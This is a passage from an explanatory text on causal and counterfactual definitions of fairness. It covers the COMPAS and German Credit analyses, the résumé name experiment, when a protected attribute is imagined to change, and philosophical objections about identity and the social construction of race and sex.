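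Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate ranges for the counterfactual fairness of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to score defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. They count scores above 5 as high. They use an algorithm and some background knowledge to build a causal graph, then sample thousands of causal models that fit both the graph and the data. Each reported range covers 95 percent of the samples.

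For women, they estimate how the chance of a high score would have changed had the defendant been a man:

| Woman's record | Change in the chance of a high score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Misdemeanour, at most two prior offences | +7.9 to +47.4 |
| Felony, at most two prior offences | −6.3 to +31.0 |
| Misdemeanour, more than two prior offences | −35.6 to +6.6 |
| Felony, more than two prior offences | −40.8 to −2.0 |

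Two of the ranges include zero, so for those women the method can't even establish the direction of the effect. The other two show effects in opposite directions. For defendants under 30 with more than two prior offences, being over 30 would have raised the chance of a high score by 2.9 to 36.7 points if the charge was a misdemeanour, and by 1.2 to 25.4 points if it was a felony.

These ranges are less conservative than the college's. A range that covers 95 percent of sampled models depends on how the researchers sample them. More data will correct a poor starting assumption about something the data can measure, but not one about a quantity like ρ. Rho and colleagues note that an analyst can approximate the worst case by using the lowest and highest samples instead.

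Rho and colleagues' result for race depends even more on their assumptions. Their final graph has no path by which race affects the score, either directly or through prior offences, so COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness automatically. Yet Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. Rho and colleagues attribute this gap to a "spurious" effect of 23.5 to 27.7 points, which comes from causes shared by race and the score, such as where people live. They consider this effect unfair and describe it as how much a non-Black defendant's chance of a high score would have risen had that person been Black.

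That description doesn't fit their own formula, which compares different people. It sets everyone's race to the same value and compares Black defendants with the rest. Because race has no effect in their graph, the range is the observed gap with a margin of error. It may well be evidence of unfairness, but we can't use it to determine what would have happened to any particular defendant.

### Two causal models of the same applicants

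Bounds cover only the models that fit a given graph, so they may not hold if the graph is wrong. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) measures how much a single arrow can change the results. He fits two causal models to 700 of the German Credit loan records, one with a direct arrow from gender to credit risk and one without it. He presents the models as two credit officers with different beliefs, though no human officers took part. He then applies each model to the same 300 applicants, approving those with at least a 70 percent predicted chance of being a good risk.

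The gaps below are the approval rate with every applicant's gender set to female, minus the rate with it set to male.

| | Direct arrow from gender to risk | No direct arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Background factors drawn afresh | −45.0 points | +9.7 points |
| Each applicant's own background factors kept | −15.0 points | +3.7 points |

One model implies that being female makes applicants less likely to get a loan, and the other that it makes them slightly more likely. The models' decisions also differ on the actual records, where no one's gender is changed. The model with the arrow approves 24 percent of the women and 83 percent of the men, while the model without it approves 44 percent and 61 percent. The two models reach different decisions for 65 of the 300 applicants.

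Accuracy doesn't help much in choosing between the two models. The model with the arrow ranks a random good borrower above a random bad one 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 55.5 percent for the other model and 50 percent for random guessing. Álvarez concludes that an assessment of bias always depends on somebody's causal model, and he objects to treating disagreement between models as noise to be averaged away.

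He is right that an auditor should disclose the disagreement, but it doesn't follow that both models are equally good. In the model with the arrow, the estimated weight of gender is 0.383. With only 700 records, this estimate is so uncertain that 0.003, almost no direct effect, is two standard errors below it. If the rest of the graph is right, a larger sample would reduce the uncertainty and could show whether the arrow belongs there, but no sample size would reduce the uncertainty about ρ.

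## What is changed, and at what moment

In the causal models so far, changing the applicant's group has meant setting A = 0 and keeping her background factors fixed. The equations don't specify what would have been different in her life. She might have had different parents, moved to a better school at eleven, or sent the same application under another name. Each of these could count as "had she been in group 0", and each gives a different answer about her score.

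The Incidental Economist's *Methods (kinda): Rubin on Rubin and Campbell* quotes the statistician Donald Rubin on the claim that a girl did well on a literature test because she is a girl. To assess that claim, we would need to know how she would have done if "converted to a boy". Rubin asks whether this means an operation at birth, hormone injections at puberty or dressing as a boy from the age of two. He argues that the missing potential outcome is ill-defined unless all of these would lead to the same test result.

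### Changes at conception and changes in circumstances

One response is to specify the earliest possible change. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) gives as an example the claim that being born with two X chromosomes causes lower salaries. The alternative, being born with an X and a Y, is clear even though nobody can bring it about. What people can bring about also changes over time, since doctors once had no way to change a patient's cholesterol.

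Glymour and Glymour (2014) had already argued that both attributes are causes, in a commentary called *Race and Sex Are Causes*. They were replying to VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), two epidemiologists who wanted to base causal questions about race on things that people can change, such as income and education. Suppose one racial group has worse health than another, and an analyst adjusts for childhood family wealth. VanderWeele and Robinson would read the remaining gap, under suitable assumptions, as the inequality that would persist if both groups had the same distribution of childhood wealth. Nobody's race changes in that scenario. But the result describes two populations, so the analyst can't infer from it how much any one person in either group was harmed.

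*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* (Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt, 2016) describes the dispute over whether race and sex can be causes as somewhat overblown. It says that denying they can be causes would be very strange, but that numerical claims need more care, such as the claim that a group of white people would have had a 20 percent lower risk of a disease had they been Afro-Caribbean. This seems right, because the number depends on which change the analyst has in mind, so it can be undefined even when the general claim is true.

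### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes leaving the applicant as she is and changing what the decision-maker believes about her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causation and Manipulability*, the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring is more plausibly read as the claim that the employer's belief about the applicant's sex causes the discrimination.

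A change in perceived attribute is fairly easy to imagine. An admissions officer reads the same file on the same afternoon but believes that the applicant belongs to group 0. The natural time for the change is when the officer first perceives her group. Greiner (2006) explained in *Causation and Manipulation, V* that the approach therefore needs an identifiable actor, such as the jury in a death penalty case or a firm that a job applicant is suing. "All employers in the United States" have no single moment of first perception, so he thought the approach could not define the effect of gender on salaries nationwide.

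In the admissions case, the result depends heavily on when the attribute is changed. Bad schooling lowered the applicant's score by 10 points before the college knew of her. If we change only the officer's belief about her protected attribute, her score stays at 70. This within-person comparison therefore gives the same verdicts as comparing different people with the same record. Rule 1, which uses the score alone, passes, and Rule 2, which adds a 10-point bonus, fails.

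Whether that result is right depends on what the college is responsible for. Greiner (2007), in *Timing Is Everything*, wrote that the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for everything that happened before the first perception. The law usually excuses an employer for earlier discrimination by others, so an analyst can take applicants' education as given. The law may be less lenient with a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students show less interest. Earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest, and we might want the university to counteract the stereotyping. If so, the analyst can't take the students' preferences as given.

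### Features fixed before the change and features that follow it

Once an analyst has chosen a date for the change, recorded features fixed before it are called pre-treatment, and those determined after it are called post-treatment. Adjusting for post-treatment features can produce post-treatment bias, as it did with working hours in the salary data.

The same feature can come before the change in one study and after it in another. In a death penalty case, the prosecutor chooses the charge before the jurors first see the defendant, so a study of the jury can take the charge as given. In a study of the prosecutor, the choice of charge is the outcome. When a feature is measured also matters. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* notes that a person's socioeconomic position at birth may confound the relationship between race and health, whereas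 their position as an adult may be one of the ways race affects health.

*Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) illustrates the bias with a company whose interviews are unfair to one group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications apply. The interviewers pass 60 men and 40 women, and a manager hires everyone who passed. An auditor who adjusts for the interview result will find no bias, because everyone who passed got a job and nobody else did. But being a woman reduced an applicant's chance of a job from 60 percent to 40 percent.

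Adjusting for the interview result can even reverse the apparent direction of discrimination. If the interviewers set a higher standard for women, the women who passed are probably better qualified on average than the men who passed. A manager who then hires the best of them will hire a larger share of the women than of the men, and the auditor may report discrimination against men.

To avoid this, Rahmattalabi and Xiang date the change before the interview and let the interview score change with it. If S(a) is the score a candidate would get when perceived as a member of group a, they estimate the average of

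Y(1, S(1)) − Y(0, S(0)),

where Y is the hiring decision. They predict interview scores from qualifications and gender, use that model to fill in the missing scores, and then predict decisions from qualifications, gender and interview score. The procedure resembles computing a counterpart from a causal model, except that the person's history stays fixed up to the interview.

They tried this on 100,000 simulated candidates, increasing the bias in the interviews while keeping the bias in the final decision constant. The estimated gender gap in hiring grew with the interviewers' bias when they placed the change before the interview, but stayed almost flat when they placed it after. Both estimates can be correct, but the second covers only the final decision, and the company is also responsible for its interviewers.

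Rahmattalabi and Xiang found a similar difference in records of American police stops. They estimated that drivers would be arrested 8.2 percentage points less often if officers perceived them as white rather than Black from the decision to search onwards, and 3.9 points less often if the perception changed only at the decision to arrest. About half of the estimated effect therefore came through the earlier stage. Both analyses take the decision to stop a driver as given, so if officers stop Black drivers on weaker grounds, the Black and white drivers in the data already differ. Adjusting for recorded features also barely changed the raw gap of 8.3 points, and unrecorded differences in what drivers did could still explain some of the 8.2-point estimate.

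### Causal parity

Rahmattalabi and Xiang define fairness as the absence of an effect from a specific change in perception at a specific time. A process satisfies what they call causal parity if

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = 0,

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the decisions a person would receive if perceived as a member of group 1 or group 0 from that time on.

Causal parity concerns an average, so the two admissions officers with opposite biases would satisfy it. A stricter version requires the average to be zero among people who share the same pre-treatment features. The stricter version implies the original, since an average of zeros is zero, but the two officers would satisfy both.

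Estimating the effect from records requires four assumptions:

- How the decision-maker perceives one person does not affect the decision about another. A recruiter who has just seen three exceptional women might break this assumption, either by expecting the fourth to be exceptional or by feeling that it is time to choose a man.
- Each perceived attribute has only one version. If the files list only men and women, for instance, the employer must not treat nonbinary people differently from others with the same recorded gender.
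- People with any given set of earlier features could be perceived either way. If all the women in a hiring pool have doctorates and all the men have only master's degrees, the analyst can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of education.
- Among people with the same earlier features, perception is unrelated to the potential outcomes, as if someone had assigned it at random.

Nobody can verify the last assumption from records. Placing the change at a later date makes the assumption more plausible, because the analyst can then adjust for more features, but it also leaves more of the earlier discrimination out of the result.

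### The résumé experiment

An experimenter can make the fourth assumption true by assigning the perceived attribute at random. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) did this in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered about 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They usually sent four per advertisement, two strong and two weaker, and in each pair randomly gave one résumé a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans.

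Employers called back 9.65 percent of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. The gap was wider for the stronger résumés (about 4.1 percentage points) than for the weaker ones (about 2.3).

Because the names were assigned at random, any other differences between the two sets of résumés were due to chance, so the 3.2-point gap is good evidence of an average effect. But no employer received the same résumé under both names, and the figures fit very different patterns of individual losses. Perhaps 3.2 percent of the résumés would have got a call only under a white-sounding name, and none only under a Black-sounding one. At the other extreme, 9.65 percent would have got a call only under a white-sounding name and 6.45 percent only under a Black-sounding one.

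If we ignore sampling error, between 3.4 and 10.3 percent of the rejected résumés with Black-sounding names would have got a call under a white-sounding name, but nobody can tell which ones. For any one of the rejected résumés, the name probably made no difference, because most would have been rejected under either name. This is compatible with serious discrimination, because an applicant with a white-sounding name could expect about 50 percent more calls from the same number of applications.

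In Rubin's description of such experiments, the unit is the résumé and the treatment is the name, so the experiments measure the effect of a name. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that changing the applicant's postcode instead could have given a different result. A name may also suggest an applicant's social class, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2025), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, doubt that anyone can separate the perception of race from such other perceptions. Researchers who test AI models by swapping names use the same basic design.

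#### What else is on the résumé

Experiments of this kind usually keep everything except the racial signal the same. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that this is a choice about what to measure, and that credible causal inference doesn't require it. The unit here is a decision-maker reading a file, and the effect of race on that unit is

y(1, v) − y(0, v′),

where y is the decision, 1 and 0 are the two races, and v and v′ are the other features in the two files. An all-else-equal effect uses the same mix of other features for both races. A within-race effect gives each race the mix that is typical of it.

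Leavitt's example is a prosecutor who reads arrest files from Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of New York, and from the Upper East Side, a rich and largely white part. Suppose an experimenter assigns race and neighbourhood to the files at random and finds the following charging rates.

| | Arrested in Brownsville | Arrested on the Upper East Side |
|---|---|---|
| Black arrestee | 60% | 40% |
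| White arrestee | 60% | 40% |

The all-else-equal effect is zero. Suppose 80 percent of Black arrestees and 20 percent of white arrestees are from Brownsville, and the rest are from the Upper East Side. Weighting the rates by these shares gives 56 percent for Black arrestees and 44 percent for white arrestees, so the within-race effect is 12 points. The experimenter can calculate both effects from the same four numbers.

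The choice between these effects can change the conclusion of a real study. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates under the within-race effect, while the all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero. Leavitt thinks the choice depends on what a racial category is, particularly whether it includes the traits people associate with it. The within-race effect is useful for showing how a policy affects a group's members as they actually live. But in the table it would be the same if the prosecutor never looked at the arrestee's race, so it can't by itself show that race influenced the decision.

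### Changing one component

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, suggest splitting race into elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which people can change. They recommend two kinds of study. One exposes decision-makers to a racial cue, as the résumé experiment did. The other compares people within a racial group, such as Black applicants who grew up in different neighbourhoods. This second design doesn't require imagining a person as another race, but it measures the effect of the neighbourhood and leaves out whatever all the applicants have in common.

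Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, apply a similar idea to exam questions. Test designers usually look for questions on which people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of success:

P(Y = 1 | Θ = θ, A = a) ≠ P(Y = 1 | Θ = θ, A = a′),

where Y = 1 is a correct answer and Θ is ability. This compares different people, but matches them on ability, usually estimated from other questions that the designers believe are fair. In the admissions case, the same method would match the applicant with someone in group 0 who also had an ability of 80, and so would reveal the 10 lost points.

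A difference of this kind doesn't show what caused it. In the 1980s, about 27 percent more boys than girls correctly answered an algebra question about basketball on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Suk and Lyu think it is unclear what would have happened if a girl had been a boy, so they ask what would have happened if she had grown up with a typical boy's exposure to sport. An experimenter could test this by giving some students a short lesson on basketball and others an unrelated lesson.

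Their other example is a question about bicycles and tricycles on a New York State algebra exam. Students who are still learning English may not know how many wheels each has. They may also have learned less algebra, because their teachers taught it in English. Suk and Lyu treat vocabulary and understanding of lessons as separate components. A short session on the prefixes "bi-" and "tri-" would change the first, and mathematics lessons in the student's own language would change the second. Suk and Lyu count only the effect of vocabulary as unfair to the student, because the question is meant to measure algebra.

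The approach replaces a puzzling comparison with an experiment that could be run, and it avoids cross-world assumptions. But Suk and Lyu also want to estimate these effects from existing exam results, which requires much stronger assumptions. For the basketball question, they make the implausible assumption that sex fully determined exposure to sport in the 1980s, so that every boy had a lot and every girl had little. They also assume that no other irrelevant difference between boys and girls affected the answers. Under these assumptions, the estimated effect of exposure is the gap between boys and girls of equal ability, which test designers already had. The calculation would give the same result if the real cause were confidence under time pressure, whereas an experiment with the basketball lesson could distinguish the two explanations.

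### Temporal depth

Loftus (2023), in *It's About Time*, describes the possible dates by their temporal depth, meaning how far back in time the imagined change occurs. In the admissions case, suppose again that the applicant lost 6 points because of weaker preparation at school and 4 because of a later lack of test coaching.

| When her group changes | Her score | Points a fair rule must add for group 1 |
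|---|---|---|
| Before she starts school | 80 | 10 |
| After school, but before any coaching | 74 | 4 |
| When the college first opens her file | 70 | 0 |

An earlier change usually sets a stricter standard for a fair decision, because the decision-maker has to undo more of what followed. It also makes the imagined applicant less like the real one. In the bottom row, she has the same schooling and score as the real applicant, and only the college's belief about her is different. In the top row, she has had a different education, and perhaps different friends and ambitions. Loftus connects this to a long-standing philosophical view that an imagined world should be as similar to our own as possible.

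Evidence also becomes weaker the further back the change is made. Loftus thinks it may be easier to measure how much unfairness the names on application forms cause today than to guess who would be applying if society had achieved equality of opportunity generations ago. Analysts therefore often know least about the change that would correct the most unfairness.

Loftus allows exceptions to the link between depth and fairness, such as health risks. Suppose a clinic offers lung scans to people at high risk of disease, and members of group 1 more often live beside busy roads. If a patient in group 1 had belonged to another group from birth, she might have grown up with cleaner air. A rule that must make the same prediction in both cases can't account for her actual exposure, so the clinic might refuse her a scan she needs. A path-specific rule that counts the exposure would serve her better.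 The same reasoning probably applies to other decisions meant to meet a need. A college that offered extra teaching to students who scored below 75 would deny the group 1 applicant teaching she needs if it treated her 70 as an 80.

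## Whether the same person could have had another race or sex

Kilbertus and colleagues use the example of a pregnant applicant who is rejected for a job and asks how she would have fared as a man. To answer her, an analyst must decide not only when her sex changes but also what, if anything, replaces her pregnancy. Suppose the employer rejects anyone who is about to be away for six months. If the analyst changes the applicant's sex and removes the pregnancy, the employer hires the resulting man. If the analyst also gives him six months of leave for an operation, the employer rejects him.

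Critics of the within-person comparison object that, in cases like this, the man may not be the same person as the applicant. They also argue that pregnancy may be part of what it is to be a woman in that workplace, rather than an effect of being one, and that the analyst has no obvious way to choose between the two men.

### Whether the counterpart is still her

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah raised the question of identity in the title of a 1990 essay, "But Would That Still Be Me?" Holland's answer was no, because he thought a unit with a different attribute is a different unit. Saul Kripke argued that nobody could have had different biological parents. If he was right, and race depends on ancestry, then nobody could have been born into another race. The answer is less clear for sex, because a woman's parents might have had a son instead, but he might not have been the same person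 as her.

David Lewis offered a way around the problem. He held that nobody exists in more than one possible world, and that "She could have been a man" is true if some other world contains a man similar enough to her, whom he called her counterpart. An analyst who accepts this doesn't have to show that the college applicant would still be herself in group 0, because her counterpart is somebody in group 0 with an ability of 80. The within-person comparison then also involves two individuals, but it matches them on ability instead of test score, so its verdicts stay the same.

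In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) argues that an analyst can find out whether race made a difference without deciding whether someone of another race would still be the same person. The analyst only needs to be able to vary race independently of the person's other properties. If being in another group would change everything about someone, it no longer makes sense to ask whether group membership caused an outcome or was only evidence of it.

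*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) adds a comparison with smoking. Some smokers would have been very different people if they had never smoked, yet researchers can still compare them with similar non-smokers and infer that smoking made them ill.

The worry about identity therefore barely weakens a complaint about a decision. It is a stronger objection to the claim that group membership *harmed* the college applicant, since we usually think people are harmed only if they themselves would otherwise have been better off. But she can restate that claim without imagining herself in another group, by saying that she would have scored 80 as a member of group 1 if group 1 had gone to better schools.

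### Whether race and sex consist of their supposed effects

A harder objection concerns what race and sex are. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) takes its title from a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and gets a $50,000 bank loan without credit or identification. Statisticians had already objected that there is no white Eddie Murphy to compare with the real one, because living as a Black man shaped his education, humour and speech.

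Kohler-Hausmann sees a more basic problem. She is a social constructivist about race, meaning she thinks practices such as slavery, colonisation and segregation created racial categories. On her view, race consists of a system of social relations, and skin colour only marks a person's place in it, so those relations can't also be effects of race. She compares isolating race from them to measuring the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay after removing each country's history, institutions, culture and language.

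Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They think that beliefs, practices and doctrines make up a person's religious status and are not effects of it, and that sex is similar. A diagram with an arrow from sex to choice of department, as in analyses of the Berkeley figures, implies that something called "Sex-On-Its-Own" exists and would keep its causal powers even if men and women chose the same departments. They doubt that such a thing exists.

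Mossé and colleagues question an assumption called modularity. A causal model is modular if an analyst can replace the equation for one variable without changing the others. They illustrate how modularity can fail with a model in which an object's colour causes its shade. Nobody can change an object from red to blue while leaving it crimson, because being crimson is a way of being red.

In the within-person computation, this failure affects the action step, in which the analyst sets A = 0 and leaves the other equations alone. Suppose the model of the admissions case includes a separate variable for the points lost to schooling, S = 10A, so that

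X = U − S.

If group membership causes bad schooling, an analyst can set A = 0 and keep S = 10 to describe a member of group 0 who went to group 1's schools. But if going to those schools is part of what it *is* to belong to group 1, that description contradicts itself, as "a blue object that is crimson" does.

Abduction is also difficult because the analyst has to divide everything about the applicant into background factors, which stay fixed, and downstream features, which her group causes. A feature that partly makes up her group fits neither category, because her group doesn't cause it and it can't stay fixed when her group changes.

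Path-specific analyses are the most vulnerable to this objection because they change the attribute along some causal paths and not others. In ordinary counterfactual fairness, everything that depends on the attribute changes with it, so the applicant's counterpart still scores 80 as long as the analyst changes the right variables.

Kohler-Hausmann would replace the imagined change with an account of what the category consists of and a moral judgement about acting on it. Suppose an employer dismisses a pregnant woman and says the reason is the physical accommodations she needs, not her pregnancy. To call this pregnancy discrimination, we have to know that needing accommodations is part of being pregnant, and judge what is fair given that. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what makes up a category, and think these contain all the information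 needed to debate which practices are discriminatory. The diagrams may be enough for that debate, but a court may also need to know whether this employer would have dismissed her anyway, which a diagram of what pregnancy consists of cannot show.

The objection also seems stronger for whole societies than for individuals. A Black student at a well-funded school is still Black, so her schooling can vary while her race stays the same, even if segregated schooling is part of what race means in her country. Kohler-Hausmann could reply that employers will interpret the school's name differently on her application than on a white classmate's.

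### Whether perceived race can be separated from the file

That reply also affects the proposal to leave the applicant unchanged and change only what a decision-maker perceives. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. The anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick. Some see her in a pointed hat with warts on her nose, and they perceive a witch casting a spell with a wand. Others see her without the hat and warts, and they perceive a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. The gestures are identical, but the two groups perceive different actions rather than the same actions with different labels.

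They think a prosecutor reads an arrest file in much the same way. Researchers usually define the effect of perceived race as the average of

Y(b, x) − Y(w, x),

where Y is the charging decision, b and w are the perceived races, and x is the rest of the file, such as a record with no prior arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write bx in the first half and wx in the second, because on their view a prosecutor never reads x on its own. They cite psychological findings in both directions. People are more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing is Black, and more likely to classify somebody as white if that person is wearing high-status clothes.

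As an invented example, suppose half the arrestees of each race are habitual offenders. Police have previously arrested 80 percent of the Black habitual offenders, 40 percent of the white habitual offenders, and none of the other arrestees.

| | Black arrestees | White arrestees |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual offenders with no prior arrests | 10% | 30% |
| Other arrestees, none with prior arrests | 50% | 50% |
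| Share of those with a clean record who are habitual offenders | 17% | 38% |

A clean record is stronger evidence that a Black arrestee is not a habitual offender than that a white arrestee is not, because police are more likely to have caught a Black habitual offender before. A prosecutor who knew this might charge white arrestees with clean records more often than Black ones, and a study that matched people on their records would report discrimination against the white arrestees. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that judging whether that report is right requires a view about how prosecutors ought to treat people whom the police have treated unequally. The college's 10 extra points for group 1 raise the same question.

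Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to a 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their charges, arrest records and other details matched. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had a limited effect on charging decisions in that jurisdiction. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the finding is evidence against discrimination only if people with matching files deserve the same treatment. With the invented figures, equal charging would be harsher on Black arrestees than the evidence warranted.

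None of this casts doubt on the arithmetic of the résumé experiment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also say they don't dispute the moral conclusions people have drawn from much work of this kind. Their argument counts against the claim that an experiment has isolated race from everything else an employer perceives. It also implies that finding no effect doesn't establish that there was no discrimination.

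### Which counterfactual world to choose

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a different problem with claims such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." On the theory that Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed, this claim is true if Nora is admitted in the possible worlds most like ours where she isn't Latina. But worlds can be alike in many respects. An analyst could keep Nora's neighbourhood, school and grades the same, or let them change so that she lives where people of her new ethnicity usually live. If her grades improve as a result of the move, the claim could be true under the second approach but false under the first.

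Lewis's first rule for ranking worlds is to avoid widespread breaches of the laws of nature. Next come, in order, matching particular facts over as much of space and time as possible, avoiding small breaches of law, and approximate similarity. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask how anyone would translate these rules into rules about social categories. Similarity can mislead even outside the social domain. It seems true that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he pressed it and it failed would be far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war.

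Causal models replace the ranking with equations that specify what stays fixed. Pearl defends this by arguing that people share a mental model of the world's causal structure. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people's causal models depend on their social position, and that no model captures wholly objective relations. The two models of the German Credit data disagreed about many of the same applicants, which gives Kasirzadeh and Smart's view some support.

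They propose that designers state ten kinds of assumption before using counterfactuals, including what the designers take race to be, whom they consulted about it, what counts as a similar world, and what they lose by turning race into a variable. Their objection is therefore more to unstated choices than to the within-person comparison itself. An analyst who publishes the equations has specified which world they mean, though others may still reject that choice.

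Kasirzadeh and Smart also make the stronger claim that counterfactual fairness may be compatible only with a biological view of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, and constructivists, as the paper describes them, keep the concept only to fight injustice. The claim does not seem to follow, because someone who thinks of race as a social position can still ask how a person would have fared in another position, just as we can ask how a tenant would have fared as a landlord.

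### Changing a signal of race

Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of these doubts. They treat an idealised intervention on race as shorthand for many specific ones, such as changing the race that an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that people disagree about what a perception of race is, but an experimenter can swap names on résumés without settling that disagreement. Rubin's point about converting a girl to a boy is a bigger difficulty, because the shorthand works only if the specific interventions have similar effects.

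Weinberger's reply explains why some specific interventions are informative about race. His three variables are a category C, such as race; a signal S, such as a name, that reliably tracks the category; and an outcome Y. The experimenter changes the signal from its value for one race to its value for another, without changing the applicant's race, and records the effect on Y. An ordinary intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, but a signal is useful only because it behaves *as if* it were still following the category. That is why Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names using birth records and a survey. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American but which respondents didn't perceive that way.

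He compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Society decides that originals are worth more than near-identical forgeries, so the value of authenticity is a social construct. An experimenter can't turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes, but could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. This measures an effect of authenticity, although being authentic is not the same as having a certificate of authenticity.

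Kohler-Hausmann describes a society in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who thought the capes caused this behaviour would misunderstand what a Royal is. Weinberger agrees, but points out that putting a cape on a commoner would still be a good test of whether people treat Royals differently on pavements.

Researchers can also block a signal. One study of traffic stops compared the racial mix of drivers stopped during the day and at night, on the assumption that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. If minority drivers make up a larger share of stops in daylight, race is probably influencing whom officers stop.

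Weinberger accepts that his method has limits. After the first American presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction doesn't settle whether Clinton's sex had counted against her, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's, and perhaps the actor should have smiled less. Once an experimenter starts to adjust gestures, it is hard to say what should stay the same. Weinberger concludes that a causal claim about Clinton's sex has no precise meaning in such a case. His method therefore suits a paper application much better than an interview. It also can't separate race from class, because an experimenter who chooses a signal has already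 assumed where one ends and the other begins.

Still, he thinks giving up causal claims altogether would severely weaken the law. An employer may reject somebody out of simple dislike, and anyone who wants to prohibit rejection because of race must be able to tell the two apart.

### Race as a summary of other features

Mossé and colleagues doubt that appealing to signals answers the constitution objection. To keep the model modular, Weinberger would have to treat names, universities, economic position and all similar traits as signals of race. Race itself would then be little more than appearance and ancestry, the view Kohler-Hausmann rejects. They also don't think replacing race with perceived race helps, because perceptions of names and schooling are bound up with perceptions of race in the same way.

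Their solution uses two causal models. The low-level model contains features such as appearance, ancestry, name and schooling. The high-level model contains race. A function τ, called an alignment, connects them by assigning a race to each combination of low-level features. Changing someone's race means changing enough of those features for τ to assign a different race. Race and the features that make it up never appear in the same model as cause and effect, so each model can be modular by itself.

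They explain the method with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. The low-level model records exact shades, and the high-level model records only "red" or "blue". Changing an object from crimson to cyan stops the bird from pecking, and so does changing it from scarlet to turquoise. In general, a high-level model is causally consistent with a low-level one if changing the low-level features and then applying τ gives the same result as applying τ first and then making the corresponding high-level change. When that holds, we can say the bird pecks because the object is red, without specifying the shade.

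Causal consistency is also the condition under which Kusner and colleagues' shorthand is harmless. For the résumé experiment, it means that

P(call | do(race 1)) − P(call | do(race 2)) = P(call | do(résumé 1)) − P(call | do(résumé 2)).

Mossé and colleagues admit that race may not summarise its components well enough to be a useful cause, and they regard this as largely an empirical question. For example, changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, may have a different effect from changing "Greg" to "Jamal". Relevance is also a problem, because two résumés that differ only in the name may describe many typical white applicants and a few untypical Black ones. An experimenter then has to argue that these two groups deserve the same treatment.

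The two models do give experimenters more freedom in choosing what to hold fixed. Suppose a man and a woman interview for the same jobs, both wearing skirts. In a single causal model, holding clothing fixed implies that it is separate from gender, which is odd because norms about skirts differ so much for men and women. With two models, an experimenter can accept that clothing is part of gender and still hold it fixed to learn how employers treat men who break the norm.

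This is a good answer to the claim that causal models can't represent race as a social construct, but it doesn't give an analyst a way to compute one person's counterpart. Unless the alignment is causally consistent, the analyst still has to choose among the ways the college applicant could have belonged to group 0. The objection about constitution then becomes Kasirzadeh and Smart's objection about the choice of world.

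Mossé and colleagues also distinguish two things that a claim of discrimination could mean. In their example, Oona's parents won't let her watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether they would let her if she were an adult, or whether they would let her if the norms of childhood were different. In the second case Oona is still a child. A similar alternative for the admissions case is the fictitious world of Bothmann and his co-authors, where the group 1 applicant stays in group 1 but loses no points for it. A complaint of this kind avoids the problem of identity, but it concerns how society treats a group, and the college could fairly say that it didn't create those conditions.

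### Whether comparing different people avoids the objections

Comparing applicants with others who have the same record avoids the worry about identity completely, because nobody has to become anyone else.

Comparing different people only partly avoids the worry about constitution. The analyst doesn't have to replace any equation, so the comparison doesn't require modularity. But the calculation about clean arrest records compared different people, and the same record still meant different things for them. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of researchers who want to send out a Black and a white job applicant with equal education. If both list a high school diploma, an employer who knows about segregated schooling may value the two diplomas differently. If the Black applicant's diploma comes from a well-known, mostly white school, the employer may make other assumptions about how he got there.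 It therefore isn't obvious which pair has equal education.

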